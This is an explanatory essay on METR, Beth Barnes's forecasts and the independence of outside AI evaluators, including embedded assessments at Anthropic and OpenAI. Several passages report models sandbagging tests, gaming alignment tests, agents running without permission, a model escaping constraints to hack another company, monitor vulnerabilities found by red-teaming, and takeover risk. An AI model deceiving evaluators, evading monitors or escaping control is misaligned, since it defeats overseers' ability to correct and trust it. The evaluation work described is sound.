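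A further uncertainty is elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. Barnes told Filan that she had no good evidence of an upper limit on what models could do. She would have found it reassuring if some necessary skill, such as recognising when to abandon a plan, had proved impossible to teach a model even with fine-tuning. But in most cases, given enough examples, the model learned to do about as well as people.

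A model might also fail a test on purpose. In 2024 Barnes thought this was implausible for the models of the day, because they would have had to plan the deception without writing any of it down. She expected it to become more plausible. Fine-tuning on examples of good work should reveal a hidden ability, but it can't help when the task is too hard for anyone to supply examples. By February 2025 she was also worried about losing the ability to read models' reasoning. The few samples of o1's reasoning that OpenAI had published already contained odd shorthand and contradictions.

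### The trial that found AI slowed developers down

In 2025 METR tested whether AI tools saved time in real work. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

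Sceptics cite this trial against METR's own chart. Barnes replies that people can overrate today's AI and still underestimate the trend, and the way METR collected the two sets of data is consistent with this. The people who set the chart's task times were new to the code, while the developers in the trial knew their projects thoroughly, so an AI assistant could help them much less. The trial also tested early-2025 tools with only 16 people, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Its more lasting lesson may be that developers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

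### Barnes's warnings and the case for slower effects

In *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in February 2025, Barnes concluded from the trend that it would not be surprising if AI systems could improve themselves without human help within two years. She thought a 1% chance of this within six to nine months was plausible. She also disputed the common assumption that experts would raise the alarm if the danger were real. "The experts are not on top of this," she said, adding that the field had far too few people and that those who did study the risk were already calling it concerning.

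She also argued that developers test at the wrong time. Most attention goes to tests just before a model's public release, but by then someone could already steal the model, staff could misuse it, and a company that has spent heavily on it will find it hard not to use it internally. Barnes wants developers to decide before a large training run, based on how close their best existing model is to each danger threshold and which precautions will be ready in time. She suggested that delaying a release for tests could even do harm, because outsiders may never learn about a model that a company keeps to itself, while the company can withdraw a released model unless it has published the weights.

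By August 2026 the danger was less hypothetical. Barnes told TIME that many risks had been theoretical until recently because "the models just weren't that capable". Earlier in the year, METR had concluded that current models might already be capable of small or temporary breakouts, in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. That assessment came two months before an OpenAI model escaped its constraints and hacked another company, but it did not prevent the incident.

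Those who expect slower effects point to how AI performs in workplaces. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six models did on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

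Naam's comparison is stronger evidence against the forecasts other people built on METR's chart than against METR's measurements. OpenAI's November 2026 report on its research has evidence for both sides. Its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is well below what the chart might lead people to expect but double the 23% reported for March.

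Barnes acknowledged in 2025 that models might remain unreliable in ways that are hard to fix. But she thinks those who want to go ahead bear the burden of proof and should be very confident that a catastrophe won't happen. She expects most people would agree that getting AI's benefits sooner isn't worth a risk of 1% or more of destroying civilisation. Even a 1% chance of an AI takeover, with a 10% chance that it kills everyone, amounts to about eight million expected deaths. Slow progress at office work would reduce that figure only if it also made a takeover less likely. A takeover might well involve hacking, which is more like the tasks on which METR's chart shows rapid progress than office work is, because a program can often check whether an attack has worked.

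## Can an outside evaluator be independent of the companies it tests?

Barnes's warnings are persuasive only if people trust METR's measurements. METR can make many of those measurements only with access from AI companies, which have a large stake in the results.

### Why Barnes left OpenAI

Barnes told TIME that a big factor in leaving OpenAI was being able to talk directly with policymakers and other AI companies "without having the lab's comms people having strong opinions". An employee who finds a dangerous ability in a model can tell the employer, but usually needs permission to tell a government or a competitor. Barnes told Filan that METR's basic mission is to "have the world not be taken by surprise by dangerous AI stuff happening". A company's own testers can't do that if nobody outside the company hears their results.

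METR used this freedom in September 2026, when its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about incidents involving AI agents, according to *Updates*, METR's list of its posts. METR can also study competitors side by side. For its 2026 study of agents running without permission, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), it had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

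### Research collaborations, not audits

In 2024 Barnes acknowledged to Filan that METR had little power over the companies. They decided what access it got, and it worked under nondisclosure agreements and had no say over whether they released a model. She called the work "research collaborations" rather than audits.

Many people had nevertheless taken the early tests of GPT-4 and Claude for audits. METR publicly corrected them, explaining that the tests were informal pilots and that it had never meant to claim to provide meaningful oversight. It had also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Its priority was to develop tests that a government, a company's own staff or another outside group could run, which didn't require it to be an auditor. METR wanted formal arrangements in which companies promised access in advance, but did not yet have any.

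The misunderstanding could benefit the companies. A developer that gave METR brief access could appear to have passed an inspection, although METR had no power to fail it.

Companies had practical reasons to limit access. Anthropic said that working with METR required significant scientific and engineering support from its own staff, and every outsider who sees an unreleased model could leak information about it. In response, METR has developed rules for handling confidential information, which it sorts into six levels (METR 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, METR reported in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they did not reach any sensitive information.

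### Equity, donations and free tokens

Barnes also had personal ties to OpenAI. She told Filan that when she left, she signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. She owned OpenAI equity, pledged 80% of it to charity, and sold it in 2023.

The pledge left her with a fifth of any gain in the value of her equity. Her team tested GPT-4 before its public update in March 2023, so she may still have owned the equity at the time. The sale ended that conflict of interest. The non-disparagement agreement was a different problem, because Barnes's job could require her to publish bad news about OpenAI's models.

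METR depends on donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED. The other supporters METR lists include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, people at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

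METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies.

But METR does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge customers to process, and uses them for its evaluations, research and engineering. METR would otherwise have to buy these tokens, and the companies could stop supplying them.

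Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes a different view of payment. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. In accounting, companies pay the firms that audit them, and the law restricts the auditors' other ties to those companies. Payment from the company under review doesn't have to rule out independence, but AI evaluators have no comparable rules.

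### From reviewing reports to working inside the companies

Until recently, METR mostly checked what companies had written about their own models. When it reviewed a pilot Anthropic report in October 2025, it admitted that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

METR could still find serious faults. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

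Barnes co-wrote another review that October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their text. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers made minor changes in response to its feedback but did not change any conclusions. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal report and expected different terms in future.

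Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced new terms for an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact some sensitive information.

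Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent of the company they test and own no equity in it. Barnes would not have met the equity requirement as an evaluator of OpenAI until she sold her equity in the company.

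In mid-November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its own embedded assessors. Each has an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Inside access had already produced useful results at both companies. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October METR published a similar test of OpenAI's monitoring, which one of its employees ran with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Both tests found new vulnerabilities, which an outsider would have had little chance of finding without the companies' help.

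### The assessment that Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested how much evidence an evaluator with this kind of access could publish. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded, with high uncertainty, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

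Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they were meant to hide.

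Readers cannot easily fill the gaps, because much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, as even the published figures do. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

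Even METR employees who did not work on the assessment have to rely on the public version. Cotra had not seen the unredacted report when she argued that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

METR's access did reveal something the public could not have known. In August Anthropic had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR had also read the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

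METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

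Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercial secrets out of print, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a parliamentary committee in confidence. This is a reasonable answer to White's objection, because competitors would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless someone leaked it.

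### The case against METR as a check on Anthropic

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and gave METR as an example. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejected the comparison.

Gyges's main objection concerns social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw from the audit. The managers who control the accountant's career shouldn't have that kind of history with the company's managers either. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the same rules.

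The second objection is financial. Gyges thinks METR cannot be independent while it accepts free tokens worth millions of dollars, even if it never resells them. METR also has indirect funding links to people with a stake in Anthropic. ARC, where METR began, received funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grantmaker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, advised Barnes's early evaluations project. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

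METR is also very small for the job, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. Gyges doubts that METR could even record what Anthropic is doing.

Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, and METR's staff know this, which gives them a reason to be agreeable. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its regulator after a critical report. Gyges argues that Anthropic could instead have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers.

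Gyges also accuses Amodei of lying to sabotage regulation, and METR of complicity for not correcting him. The essay's evidence that METR is a weak check is much stronger than its evidence of bad faith. METR itself disclosed the social ties, and it had said years earlier that it was not an auditor.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, came close to conceding the point about regulation nine days after Gyges's essay appeared. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. Companies do not usually make standardised claims about risk that someone could check. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, since training may have taught it to game alignment tests. If she is right, even an auditor with no ties to Anthropic would lack an agreed standard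 to apply.

METR's best answer to concerns about its social ties is its published criticism of Anthropic. In May, METR found that one of Anthropic's reports did not support the report's own conclusion, and in November it thought Anthropic might have missed its own warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would not have published either finding. The ties could still have an effect, because readers can't see any criticisms that METR's staff softened or decided not to make.

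METR's ban on donations from AI company employees does not resolve the objection about Anthropic's investors. However, if the RAND grant is part of the $71 million METR announced in August, it is only about a seventh of that sum, so METR could probably survive without it.

Gyges is right about staffing if METR's job is to supervise Anthropic. The November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or a little over half a year's work for one person. That may be enough to study one question at one company, but it is far too little to monitor everything Anthropic does. METR can use its new funding to hire more people, but only Anthropic or lawmakers can make its access permanent.

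### What would settle the dispute

A law requiring companies to admit evaluators would remove the threat of losing access after a harsh report. In September, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed to ask Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic whether the law should require independent testing before a model's release or leave the companies to decide if a model needs it (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

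Evaluators would also need a stronger right to publish. Anthropic gave up its veto, but its redactions still removed most of METR's best evidence. A regulator or another neutral body could decide which redactions were justified. A second group of experts could read the full text and judge whether the evidence supported the conclusions. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter, not only access.

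It would be harder to find money and staff free of ties to the companies. Public funding could replace free tokens and donations from people with a stake in AI companies. But many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models have worked at the companies that build them, as Barnes has, or have friends there. A government evaluator would have to recruit from the same small field. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results, which METR could do without a new law.
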